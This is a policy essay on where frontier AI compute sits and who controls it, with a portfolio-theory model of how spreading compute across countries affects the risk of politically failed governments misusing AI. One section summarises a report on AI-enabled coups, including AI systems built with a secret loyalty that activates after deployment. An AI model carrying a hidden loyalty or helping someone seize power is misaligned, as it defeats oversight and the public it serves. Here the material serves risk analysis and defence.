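# Spreading frontier AI compute across countries as a hedge against political failure

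## Where frontier AI compute is and what it means to control it

Building and running the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Frontier compute means clusters of these chips large enough to train such models or run them for a mass public. Most of it is in the United States, so what people do with advanced AI depends a good deal on one country's politics. That country might suffer a political failure, meaning that its government, or a group that seized it, uses AI to take or abuse power with no effective check. Some people therefore want other countries to hold a share of the compute as insurance. Others reply that each new holder adds another government that can fail and another site that thieves can break into. Weighing these arguments requires knowing where the chips are and who decides what they run.

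### What the chips do

Developers use frontier compute for training, experiments and inference. In training, chips process a vast amount of data and adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. In experiments, researchers do trial runs to learn how to train the next model. Inference is running the finished model for users.

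*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI was using data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Over that year, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference for around a billion users. In 2024 research took the larger part, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. So developers still need chips after they have trained a model. A state with stolen weights and a few hundred chips could let some analysts use the model, but it could not run an economy or an army on it.

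Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 rates about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chip specifications, and real performance depends on the workload. By this measure, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide.

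Governments have focused on compute because it resembles heavy industry more than any other ingredient of AI does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes four properties that make compute easier to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. They are excludable because a government can stop a physical object from reaching a buyer. Officials can count chips and check the count, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps of the chip supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from someone because they are files that can be copied any number of times. Skilled people can carry what they know across a border.

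Controlling compute gives only limited control over AI. Some small, specialised models could be dangerous even on little hardware, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Sastry and colleagues also warn that governing AI through compute can itself centralise power, which raises the same concern as a single dominant state.

### Where the chips are

The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate draws on customs records and data on domestic production, so it shows where chips arrived but not who uses them or for what. It also covers all AI compute, and the US share of frontier compute could be higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that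 the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) had under half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for other work, such as choosing which advertisements people see. The gap between the two countries is wide among the very largest sites. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

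An older estimate, still cited, puts the United States' share at 75% and China's at 15%. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which lists about 500 machines found in public sources. To be included, a machine needed, when it started up, at least 1% of the performance of the fastest one then running. In March 2025 the fastest had 200,000 chips, so a cluster of about 2,000 similar chips would have qualified. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think its split between countries is broadly representative, but that is a judgement about machines they could not see.

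Using the same database up to July 2025, the Federal Reserve paper *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) put the US share at 74%, China's at 14% and the European Union's at 4.8%, but called the data on Chinese high-end compute unreliable. Totals for the same month calculated from the Federal Reserve's later *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) are about 69% for the United States, 18% for China and 4% for the EU, and the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figure as a lower bound.

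Counting by owner shifts China's share in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That excludes compute they rent in data centres abroad and smuggled chips, which on Epoch AI's median estimate would raise the share to 8% or more. China's share also looks larger when measured in gigawatts of power than in computing capacity, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise on European AI policy, puts the country's share at 11.5% in gigawatts and about 5% in H100-equivalents for the same stock of chips.

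China's share is thus anywhere from 5% to 18%, depending on the method. By every method, the US leads and everyone besides the US and China has a small share. The EU's is under 5%, and other regions have even less. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a census by University of Oxford researchers of the data-centre hubs that nine big cloud companies rent out to the public. Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in such a hub, and South Africa was the only African one.

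### Four kinds of control

All these shares are calculated as if a country either had compute or did not. The Oxford Internet Institute once listed Amazon's data centre in Frankfurt as one of only seven places in the world that housed one class of the company's AI machines. Germany is the host state, the state where the compute is located. It is also a holder if it can decide on its own how the compute is used, which depends on several things besides location.

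**Territory** is the most obvious basis for control. Germany can send police into a data center on its soil, order its power cut, or pass a law on what may run there. International law gives a state its firmest claim over what happens on its own territory, and the 72% figure measures this kind of control.

A company in Seattle **owns** the Frankfurt site. A state can also claim authority over its citizens and companies when they act abroad, and both the United States and China have laws that require their firms to hand over data wherever they store it. Control through ownership is, if anything, more concentrated than control through territory. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. The 71% is close to the 72% only by coincidence, since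 the five companies commonly build abroad and other firms own plenty of compute inside the United States.

The Oxford census shows how far the two can diverge. Of its 132 hubs with AI chips, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. But The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. At least 61 American-run hubs, then, stood on foreign soil, and at least 21 of the EU's 27 had a non-European operator. (A hub is a hub whatever its size, which is why the American share of the count looks so low.)

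*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has some legal reach over about 76% of the world's compute. The paper catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American firms operated 48% of them by investment value, and 56% among projects with a reported AI use. It combined the 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of large-scale data-centre capacity is on American soil (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Repeating the sum with Epoch AI's 72% for the share on American soil, the 56% for AI projects and no American reach into China's 10% gives about 82%. Both figures are rough, because more than a third of the investment value in the dataset had no identifiable operator and data collection stopped in 2024. Legal reach is also weaker than control, because the host state has claims of its own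 and the company may resist both governments.

**Chip supply** gives control over whether a data centre can grow or replace its hardware. Of the five main designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American and Huawei is Chinese. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the advanced silicon in the leading chips. Outside the United States, dependence on American designs is nearly total. Every AI project there whose chips Richardson and colleagues could identify used at least some American designs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

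The United States uses this position through export controls, laws that require a government licence to send goods such as AI chips abroad. These controls are most powerful when chips are scarce. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build, which increases American leverage. Refusing a licence does not affect chips that are already installed, so a government that wants influence over those has to work through the operator or the host.

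**Model weights**, unlike chips and buildings, can be withdrawn without moving any equipment. A server in Frankfurt is of little use for frontier AI without a frontier model to run on it, and the companies that train such models are concentrated in the United States and China. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (Poleg) shows that these two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. If Anthropic, an American developer that rents much of its compute from Amazon, ran its models in Frankfurt, Germany would have the building and Amazon the machines, but Anthropic could still withdraw the models in an afternoon.

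Model weights can move between countries far more easily than chips can. Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without asking permission. This gives a state that owns chips, but not one without them, a somewhat weaker model to fall back on if foreign companies cut it off.

The Frankfurt site is on German territory and has an American owner. American and Taiwanese companies supply its chips, and its weights belong to whichever country trained the model it is running. By the strict definition, Germany is a host but not a holder. The United States comes much closer to being a holder, in Frankfurt and especially at home, but even at home it mostly has to act through private companies. By 2025, private companies had about 80% of the computing performance in the database that Pilz and colleagues compiled.

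Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met the Oxford researchers' modest standard for sovereignty over compute, which requires data centres on a country's own territory under a domestically owned operator. Their census left out small local providers, so this result slightly understates domestic control. Governments that want more control can now buy "sovereign AI" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these packages increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers in a different way.

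### How the shares may change

Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031, with surprisingly little change in who has it. China would have about 15%, Europe about 5% after a brief rise to 8% in 2028, and the rest of the world about 11%. The United States would have the remainder, a bit less than 70%, so any errors in the other three estimates affect the American one. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts, which again overstates China's share.

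Announced plans look more dispersed. The Federal Reserve has added up the AI clusters that companies and governments say they will build by 2030, excluding China because it lacked information. The United States has about 54% of that total, the EU a little over 3%, and all other countries 43%. Much of that 43% may never be built. Places like the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India have announced multi-gigawatt projects that will be hard to connect to a grid, and the Federal Reserve counted projects without a date in the 2030 total. Still, the gap between 11% and 43% gives a fair idea of how open the question is, and most of the uncertainty is about countries outside the United States, China and the EU.

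The same forecast includes a more ambitious variant in which Europe triples its share to 15%. Nearly all of the gain comes from other regions' shares, including about nine percentage points from the United States, because chip factories are already working close to their limit. At this level of supply, spreading compute mostly means dividing the same stock differently. Part of Europe's gain would also come from American AI companies building there, which would mean European states hosted more compute without controlling it.

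## Compute as a portfolio: what spreading it can and cannot reduce

Dividing the world's compute among countries is much like dividing a fixed sum of money among investments, and the mathematics of investing carries over fairly well. The model below applies it to political failure. Its percentages are round numbers chosen for illustration, not forecasts, but the model shows which assumptions the case for spreading compute depends on.

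### The share in failed hands

Suppose several states are holders, and state i holds a share wᵢ of the world's frontier compute, with the shares adding up to one. Amazon's Frankfurt data centre counts towards the American share, because Germany only hosts it. Suppose also that each state has the same probability p of political failure over some period, say the next twenty years. Let B be the share of the world's compute held by states that fail. If only two states fail, one with 20% and one with 10%, B is 30%.

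Spreading compute does not change the average value of B. Each state adds its share times its chance of failing, and since that chance is p for every state, the average is p(w₁ + w₂ + …) = p. If p is 10%, the average is 10% whether one state holds all the compute or a hundred states hold equal shares. With one holder, there is a 10% chance that all compute is in failed hands and a 90% chance that none is. With a hundred equal holders that fail independently, some compute will nearly always be in failed hands, usually about a tenth of it.

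The economist Harry Markowitz met the same difficulty in *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the paper that founded modern portfolio theory. He showed that an investor who cares only about expected return never has a reason to diversify, since putting everything into the security with the highest expected return does at least as well. Diversifying is plainly sensible, so he concluded that investors must also care about something else. He proposed variance, the average squared distance between the actual return and the expected one.

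The variance of B takes a few lines to derive. Let Fᵢ equal 1 if state i fails and 0 if it does not, so that B is the sum of all the wᵢFᵢ. Each Fᵢ has variance p(1 − p). Any two of them have covariance r·p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between political failures. At r = 0, one country's failure gives no information about another's, and at r = 1 all countries fail together or none does. The variance of a weighted sum has a term for each state, with its weight squared, and a term for each pair of different states:

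Var(B) = p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ² + r·p(1 − p) Σ wᵢwⱼ (i ≠ j)

Call the sum of squared shares H. The shares add up to one, so all the products wᵢwⱼ together, including each state's share times itself, also add up to one. The products for different states must then add up to 1 − H, which gives

Var(B) = p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)]

H measures concentration. It is 1 if a single state has all the compute and 1/n if n states have equal shares, so 1/H works as an effective number of holders. Spreading compute lowers H and changes nothing else in the formula. How much this reduces the variance of B depends on r. With p at 10% and independent failures (r = 0), going from one holder to five equal ones cuts the variance by four fifths, and the standard deviation falls from 30 percentage points to about 13. If r is 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to 23 points, and even an infinite number of equal holders would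 leave it at 21.

That floor is a general result, which *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) calls the "law of the average covariance". If holdings tend to move together, results stay widely dispersed however many holdings there are. Markowitz's original illustration, quoted in McGraw Hill's *Economics (McConnell) AP Edition, 19th Edition*, was a portfolio of sixty railway securities. Railways tend to have their bad years together, so the sixty give less protection than the same number spread across railways, mines, utilities and factories. Twenty allied democracies with similar media, parties and economies might also tend to fail together. Nobody knows the true r for political failure.

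Lower variance is worth having only if damage grows faster than the share of compute in failed hands. If damage grows with the square of that share, for instance, five independent holders cut the expected damage by 72% compared with a single holder. If damage is proportional to the share, only the average matters and spreading has no benefit. If a small share is enough to do most of the damage, spreading makes matters worse. The case for spreading therefore depends on what a failed government can do with a little compute and what it can do only with a lot.

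### Two harms that pull in opposite directions

Domination harm occurs only if failed governments' share of compute, B, is large enough for them to overpower everyone else. For example, a dictatorship could use AI to disarm its rivals and then rule without any outside check. Any-holder harm is what a single failed or careless holder can cause, however small its share, for example by using a capable model to design a pathogen and letting it escape. Domination harm is an extreme case of damage that grows faster than B, because there is no damage until B crosses a threshold. Any-holder harm is the opposite extreme, because the first failed holder does all the damage.

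Assume for now that domination takes more than half of the world's compute, that failed governments pool their compute, and that p is 10%. With one holder, both harms have a 10% probability, because each happens exactly when that holder fails.

With five equal holders that fail independently, domination requires at least three failures. The probability of exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%, and four or five failures add another 0.05%, for a total of 0.86%. Any-holder harm requires only one failure. The chance that none of the five fails is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the risk of any-holder harm is 41%.

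In the model, spreading compute lowers the risk of domination by about 9 percentage points and raises the risk of any-holder harm by 31, so it is worth doing only if domination is more than 31/9.1 ≈ 3.4 times as bad as any-holder harm. People who think a worldwide dictatorship armed with AI could last for centuries will put the ratio far above that, while those who fear a pandemic that kills billions may put it below one. The model doesn't determine this ratio, but it separates disagreement about how likely political failure is from disagreement about which of its results would be worse.

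Most of the protection against domination comes from the first few holders:

| Equal, independent holders (p = 10%) | Domination risk | Any-holder risk | Break-even ratio against one holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 3 | 2.8% | 27% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 41% | 3.4 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 61% | 5.2 |

Going from three holders to five is worthwhile only if domination is at least about 7 times as bad as the harm any single holder can cause. Going from five to nine requires a ratio of about 26, because with five holders there is almost no domination risk left to remove, while each added government is another that can fail.

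### Changing the assumptions

The break-even ratio hardly depends on p, the chance that each state fails. It is 3.9 when p is 1%, 3.3 at 20% and 3.9 at 30%, so people who disagree widely about the odds of political failure could still agree about whether to spread compute. This stops being true as p nears 50%. Above 50%, a majority of holders is more likely than not to fail, and spreading compute also raises the risk of domination.

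Suppose the five states' failures are correlated, so that half the time they all fail or stand together and the other half they fail independently. The pairwise correlation is then 0.5, the domination risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.86% = 5.4%, and the any-holder risk is 25%. Compared with fully independent failures, spreading removes half as much domination risk and adds half as much any-holder risk. The break-even ratio is therefore unchanged at 3.4, so this kind of correlation reduces how much the decision matters but not which option is better.

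Correlation can take other forms. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a worldwide wave of authoritarianism in which each state has even odds of failing, and no chance of failure otherwise. Each state's overall risk is still 10%, and r is 0.44, a little lower than before. But in a wave, three or more of the five fail half the time, so the domination risk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, the same as with a single holder, while the any-holder risk is 19%. The variance of B still falls by 44%, so variance can be a poor guide to the chance of crossing a threshold. Spreading compute can help in one case and not in another with nearly the same r, so a measured correlation would not be enough to show whether it helps. It also matters whether a bad period raises every country's risk at once.

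Much of this depends on failed governments pooling their compute, which may be unrealistic because dictators often fall out. If failed governments never cooperate, five equal holders cannot produce domination, because none of them has a majority. Ruling out cooperation makes little difference when failures are independent, lowering the ratio only from 3.4 to 3.1. In the wave scenario it makes a large difference, because spreading goes from useless to worthwhile at a ratio of about 0.9. The more closely political failures go together, the more the value of spreading depends on whether the failed governments would be allies or enemies.

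The results change most when states are not equally likely to fail. Suppose the leading state has a 5% chance of failure and the other four have 10% each. Leaving all compute with the leading state puts both risks at 5%. Splitting it equally among the five lowers the domination risk to 0.6% but raises the any-holder risk to 38%, and the break-even ratio rises to about 7.4. The average share of compute held by failed states also rises, from 5% to 9%, because compute moves from a safer state to riskier ones. If the leading state's chance of failure is instead 20%, the break-even ratio is about 1.5, and splitting lowers the average share from 20% to 12%.

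Much of the dispute over spreading compute is about whether the United States is more or less stable than the countries that would host the compute instead. Markowitz noted that in the extreme case, where one security has a much higher return and a lower variance than all the others, the best portfolio can consist of that security alone.

### The shares as they are

Compute is already split between countries. Epoch AI's figures of 72% for the United States and 10% for China give H = 0.72² + 0.10² ≈ 0.53, if the remaining 18% is scattered enough that its squared shares are negligible. The effective number of holders, 1/H, is then 1.9. Putting all of the remaining 18% in one country lowers it to 1.8. Epoch AI's older split, about 75% and 15%, gives 1.7, and the other territorial estimates give similar results. If legal reach matters more than location, the earlier estimate of roughly 82% for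 American reach gives about 1.5.

With an effective number just under two, the variance of B is nearly as low as it would be with two equal rivals, but the world is much less safe from domination. Two equal rivals would both have to fail before failed governments held a majority of compute. The United States holds 72%, so its failure alone is enough. If it does not fail, all the other countries together hold only 28%. The world's domination risk is therefore the chance that the United States fails.

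Moving ten points abroad would leave the United States with 62%. If the ten points go to a new holder, H falls to about 0.40 and the effective number rises to 2.5. The domination risk does not change, because 62% is still a majority. If only the United States and China can now cause such harm, and each holder has the same 10% chance of doing so, adding a third holder raises the any-holder risk from 19% to 27%. On these assumptions the transfer raises one risk without lowering the other, so it does net harm however bad domination would be. The ambitious European variant in the Europe 2031 forecast takes about nine points from the American share, which would also leave the United States with a majority.

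The benefit comes all at once, when the American share drops below half. Suppose the United States has 49%, China 10%, and three other states about 14% each. Domination then requires the United States and at least one other state to fail, which lowers the risk from 10% to 3.4%. Reaching that distribution today would mean moving 23 points, more than twice China's present share. It is hard to imagine moving that much of the existing stock, but the stock is growing very fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed stock grows at the same rate, about three fifths of it is always less than a year old, and the American share could fall below half within a year if the United States received only 35% of the new chips.

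The United States is getting far more than that. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate gives it 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). If nothing changed, the American share of the total would rise towards 78% and the effective number of holders would fall to about 1.6.

A large transfer also looks better when it starts from two holders than it did in the earlier example. The any-holder risk is already 19% with the United States and China in place, so moving to five equal holders adds 22 points instead of 31, and the break-even ratio falls to 2.4. Because a five-way split does well while a ten-point transfer does nothing, a small transfer may be worse than either keeping the present shares or changing them drastically.

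### How much compute is enough to dominate

These results depend on the guess that domination takes a majority of the world's compute. With five equal holders, a threshold above 60% makes little difference, and the break-even ratio becomes 3.1. If 40% is enough, two failures can lead to domination, the risk of domination is 8.1%, and spreading is worthwhile only if domination is at least 17 times as bad as any-holder harm. If a fifth is enough, each of the five could dominate alone, and spreading would quadruple the risk of domination. A threshold of 70% would strengthen the case for the modest policy, because moving ten points would then take the United States just below the threshold.

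The most detailed attempt to work out when a lead becomes domination gives no such threshold. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks whether an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task a human can) shrinks or grows once the leader starts to use it. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that compounds, so that the follower cannot catch up on a relevant timescale through any policy available to it. Under this definition, the initial size of a lead does not determine whether it is decisive.

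His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely their economies use AI, and in hardware. Each gap tends to close as rivals copy ideas and build data centres, but the gaps also reinforce one another. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI attracts wider use. Higher income pays for more hardware. A bloc can't use more AI than its hardware can run.

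These feedbacks can widen the lead even if neither gap would grow by itself. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if the product of the two link strengths, from use to quality and from quality to use, exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own. If each gap would close by about 20% a year on its own, the product of the closing rates is 0.04, so two links with a strength of just over 0.2 each are enough. Sytsma thinks strengths between 0 and 1 are possible, because nobody has data on them yet.

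He ran 4,000 simulations with settings drawn at random from wide ranges and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. About a fifth of the runs ended in convergence, and the length of the head start barely changed this fraction. A longer head start did make the divergent runs more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the proportion of runs where the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years rose from 46% after a three-month lead to 62% after a two-year one. At that gap, a leader that spends a tenth of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's whole economy each year. In the remaining divergent runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

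These frequencies depend partly on the range Sytsma chose for one setting, so they are not probabilities. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, meaning that better AI directly speeds up the making of still better AI. Sytsma drew the setting for this effect evenly from a range that was positive over five eighths of its length, so most runs were set up to include an explosion. The upper end of that range comes from published estimates of automated AI research combined with two fractions that Sytsma assumed. Roughly three quarters of the runs with an explosion reached that gap, compared with about one in twenty of those without, more than half of which converged. Whether a lead in AI turns into dominance in this model therefore depends mostly on whether AI improves itself, and how fast.

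Compute shares matter most in the runs without an explosion. Of the 82 that still reached a 100-fold gap, 80 did so through the hardware loop, in which the leader's income buys chips, the chips allow wider use of AI, and wider use improves the AI and raises income again. Spreading compute would act directly on that loop. Late countermeasures also worked much better in the runs without an explosion. Sytsma had the follower impose strong controls on advanced chips and on the leader's expansion once the leader was five times as rich. This prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an explosion and in 12% of those with one. The controls represented a rival's sanctions and did not include a transfer of compute, so they are only indirect evidence of how a transfer would perform.

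Sytsma may understate the importance of hardware to an intelligence explosion. For simplicity, he set the direct effect of hardware on AI quality to zero, so chips improve AI in his model only by letting people use more of it. But developers such as OpenAI spend a large part of their compute on research. If experiments need chips, a country with a small share of them would find it harder to keep up in an explosion than the model implies, and a country with a large share would find it easier.

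The present gap between the United States and China is also at the edge of what he tested. His largest head start in any one dimension is about seven to one before the feedbacks act, and the American lead over China is 7.2 to one (72% against 10%). The American lead over the rest of the world combined is only 2.6 to one. Which ratio is relevant depends on whether the other countries would act as one bloc, which a two-bloc model cannot address.

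A cheap, capable model from a rival would not necessarily close the gap. In a companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses DeepSeek as an example to argue that efficiency gains may let a follower match the leader's AI but still lag far behind in the infrastructure needed to use it.

Sytsma says that economic advantage gives a capacity for dominance but that the intention to use it is a separate, political matter, and he leaves open whether the advantage would turn into military or political control. Political failure supplies the intention. In the portfolio model, domination harm therefore occurs only when failed governments hold most of the compute and conditions also let them turn it into control. If the conditions for control hold only half the time, domination is half as likely with or without spreading, and the break-even ratio in the example with five independent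 holders doubles to 6.8.

His model has no fixed threshold for domination, because the outcome depends on whether leads erode or compound. If leads erode, even 72% of compute may not be enough for lasting domination, so spreading it adds little protection. If they compound, a state that fails politically with 40% might end up with nearly everything, and a majority rule understates the danger. The case for spreading is strongest in between, where gaps would widen through hardware and income but a different division of the chips could still reverse them.

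### What the arithmetic leaves out

The portfolio model treats failures as a single draw at one moment, but real failures happen at different times and some of them end. If a failed government lasts ten years on average, three of five governments may fail within a century without their failures ever overlapping, so the domination risk from independent failures is lower than the model estimates. Markowitz listed the same limitation in his own model, where the investor's beliefs about each security stay fixed.

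Any-holder harm also becomes a weaker argument against spreading compute over time. The cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, and Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how this steadily enlarges the set of actors with a reason to acquire it. Some of them will need no share of frontier compute to do harm, so a new holder adds less danger. If there is a 50% chance that some outsider will cause the harm anyway, the break-even ratio for five independent holders falls from 3.4 to 1.7.

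In the model, states do not react to one another, and a state's chance of failure does not depend on how much compute it has. Markowitz noted in a footnote that his results hold only under a similar assumption, that expected returns do not depend on the investor's own portfolio. This is nearly true for a small investor but doubtful for compute, since a country with most of the world's chips offers a bigger prize to anyone planning to seize power. If concentration raises p for the leading state, spreading compute lowers the average of B as well as its variance, which makes the case for spreading much stronger. Reactions abroad could weaken that case. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game in which cooperation gives the highest growth but sabotage is each side's dominant strategy. If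 that is right, a new holder of compute might have its data centres attacked, or start attacking others.

The model also counts any-holder harm once, however many holders fail. That is about right for a pandemic but wrong for repression at home, because each failed government adds its own victims. With five independent holders the expected number of failures is 0.5, against 0.1 with one, and counting every failure separately raises the break-even ratio from 3.4 to 4.4. The model's p also leaves out carelessness and theft, which add risk even at sites in well-governed countries. A failed government with a tenth of the world's compute is more dangerous if it also has nuclear weapons and a large army. A government that needs its partners' consent to use shared chips is not a holder in the model's sense, so voting rules could change these results even if the chips stay where they are.

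## How compute in other countries could limit the damage from one government's failure

The portfolio model adds up the chips that failed governments hold. It does not cover what people in other countries could do with the remaining chips, which determines the value of keeping some compute abroad. What they could do depends on how a government would use AI to escape the checks on its power.

Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the power on. If enough of them refuse, the attempt usually collapses. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit by doing those people's jobs. A leader could replace staff with AI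 systems that obey him personally, whatever the law says. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty that shows only after they are in use throughout the army and civil service. A small group could also keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else can respond.

The proposed remedies are mostly domestic, such as audits for hidden loyalties and access to the best models for more than one branch of government. If those remedies fail, other countries may still constrain a ruler who no longer needs his own citizens.

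### Why dictatorships last longer without rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) argues that independent states shorten the life of totalitarian regimes, so a totalitarian world government could last far longer than any regime so far. The legal scholar Ilya Somin used this argument against world government, first on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy and later in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Somin says rivals can overthrow a totalitarian regime, as the Allies did Nazi Germany, or their example can unsettle its subjects and prompt reforms that bring it down, as in the Soviet bloc in the late 1980s. Other countries also give people somewhere to flee. A world government would have no rivals, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Like Caplan, Somin adds that technology could help it last, through better surveillance, longer-lived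 rulers and loyalty screening of their successors.

Somin illustrates the danger with a democratic world government that has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, the chance that it becomes one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Somin gives 37%, which is roughly the chance that it stays democratic, so the correct figure makes his case stronger.

How long a dictatorship lasts matters as much as how often one begins. If a country has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year and its dictatorships last 20 years on average, it will spend about a sixth of its time under dictatorship in the long run. If they last 200 years, that share rises to two thirds. Outside powers that could shorten a dictatorship would therefore be valuable even if they did nothing to prevent one.

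The historical record is more mixed than Somin's examples suggest. The Soviet Union, itself totalitarian, helped defeat Nazi Germany, so a rival does not have to be free to be useful. North Korea has survived for more than seventy years beside a much richer and freer neighbour, so a good example can fail to bring change for decades.

The power of example also applies poorly to compute. It worked in the Soviet bloc because discontented citizens could protest in large numbers and officials could lose faith in the system. In an AI-enabled coup, the ruler depends much less on citizens or officials. Force and exit still apply because they work from outside. Compute adds two further possibilities that Somin had no reason to consider. Countries that host data centres can switch them off, and experts with their own compute can study what a government's AI can do. Resisting by force takes a large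 share of the world's compute, detecting abuse takes very little, and exit and switching off data centres fall in between.

### Outside powers that can resist

If a failed government tries to impose its will abroad, other states need enough AI to defend their networks, run their armies and keep their economies going. How much they need depends on whether AI favours attack or defence, which nobody knows yet. If defenders needed one unit of compute for every three the attacker had, holding off a failed American government with 72% of the world's compute would take 24%. All other countries together have 28%, which would be enough, but without China they have only 18%. If defenders had to match the attacker unit for unit, even all of them together would fall far short. Existing nuclear arsenals might deter an attack however compute was divided, unless AI also made it possible to find and destroy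 them.

These states have to hold compute themselves, not just host it. A host state could seize the data centres on its soil in an emergency, but it would not have the American developer's models. It would have to run open-weight ones with whatever engineers it could find, which is probably better than nothing but a poor substitute for years of experience running the chips. Resistance also has to come early, since Sytsma's simulations suggest that sanctions do little once a lead becomes self-reinforcing.

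### A refuge for companies and researchers

A developer can refuse its government's demands more easily if it can move to another country. This option helps even if the developer never leaves, because the government has a reason to push less if it knows that pushing too hard will drive away a leading AI company.

A whole company could move abroad only if its hosts had an enormous amount of compute. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Anton Leicht describes a frontier developer as a fairly thin wrapper around its compute, and Anthropic alone has about a million of Amazon's chips coming online at one site. He concludes that no developer could simply move abroad soon, because no group of democracies has comparable compute, and the American government could cut off whatever the company left behind.

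A smaller refuge with a few thousand chips could support researchers who have left a compromised developer and want to continue safety work or explain publicly what they saw. They could not train a frontier model with so few chips, and they might not be legally able to take their former employer's models with them. A developer that already runs part of its business abroad would keep some revenue, staff and computing capacity after a break with its own government. Building up foreign operations takes years, so it has to begin before anyone needs them.

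### Switching off a share of world supply

Leicht's most distinctive argument is that a country hosting data centres has leverage because it can shut them down. He thinks that taking 10% of the world's inference compute offline would raise prices everywhere, including in the United States. He compares such hosts to members of the oil cartel OPEC, whose single-digit shares of world supply have often helped them negotiate with superpowers. The leverage is greatest if frontier developers are using the compute, since a government switching off its own little-used machines would have little effect abroad. A host state can have this leverage without being a holder, because it does not need to run anything itself.

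How much the price rises depends on how easily users can do without AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is e, cutting supply by a share s multiplies the price by about (1 − s)^(−1/e). A 10% cut raises the price by about 23% if e is 0.5 and by about 69% if it is 0.2. As an economy comes to depend more on AI, e is likely to fall, which would increase the leverage gained by cutting supply.

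The 1973 oil embargo shows both the promise and the limits of withholding a resource to put pressure on a government. Arab producers took around 7% of the world's oil off the market, and the price roughly quadrupled. The United States then brokered Israeli withdrawals near the Suez Canal, but it kept arming Israel, and the embargo ended after about five months.

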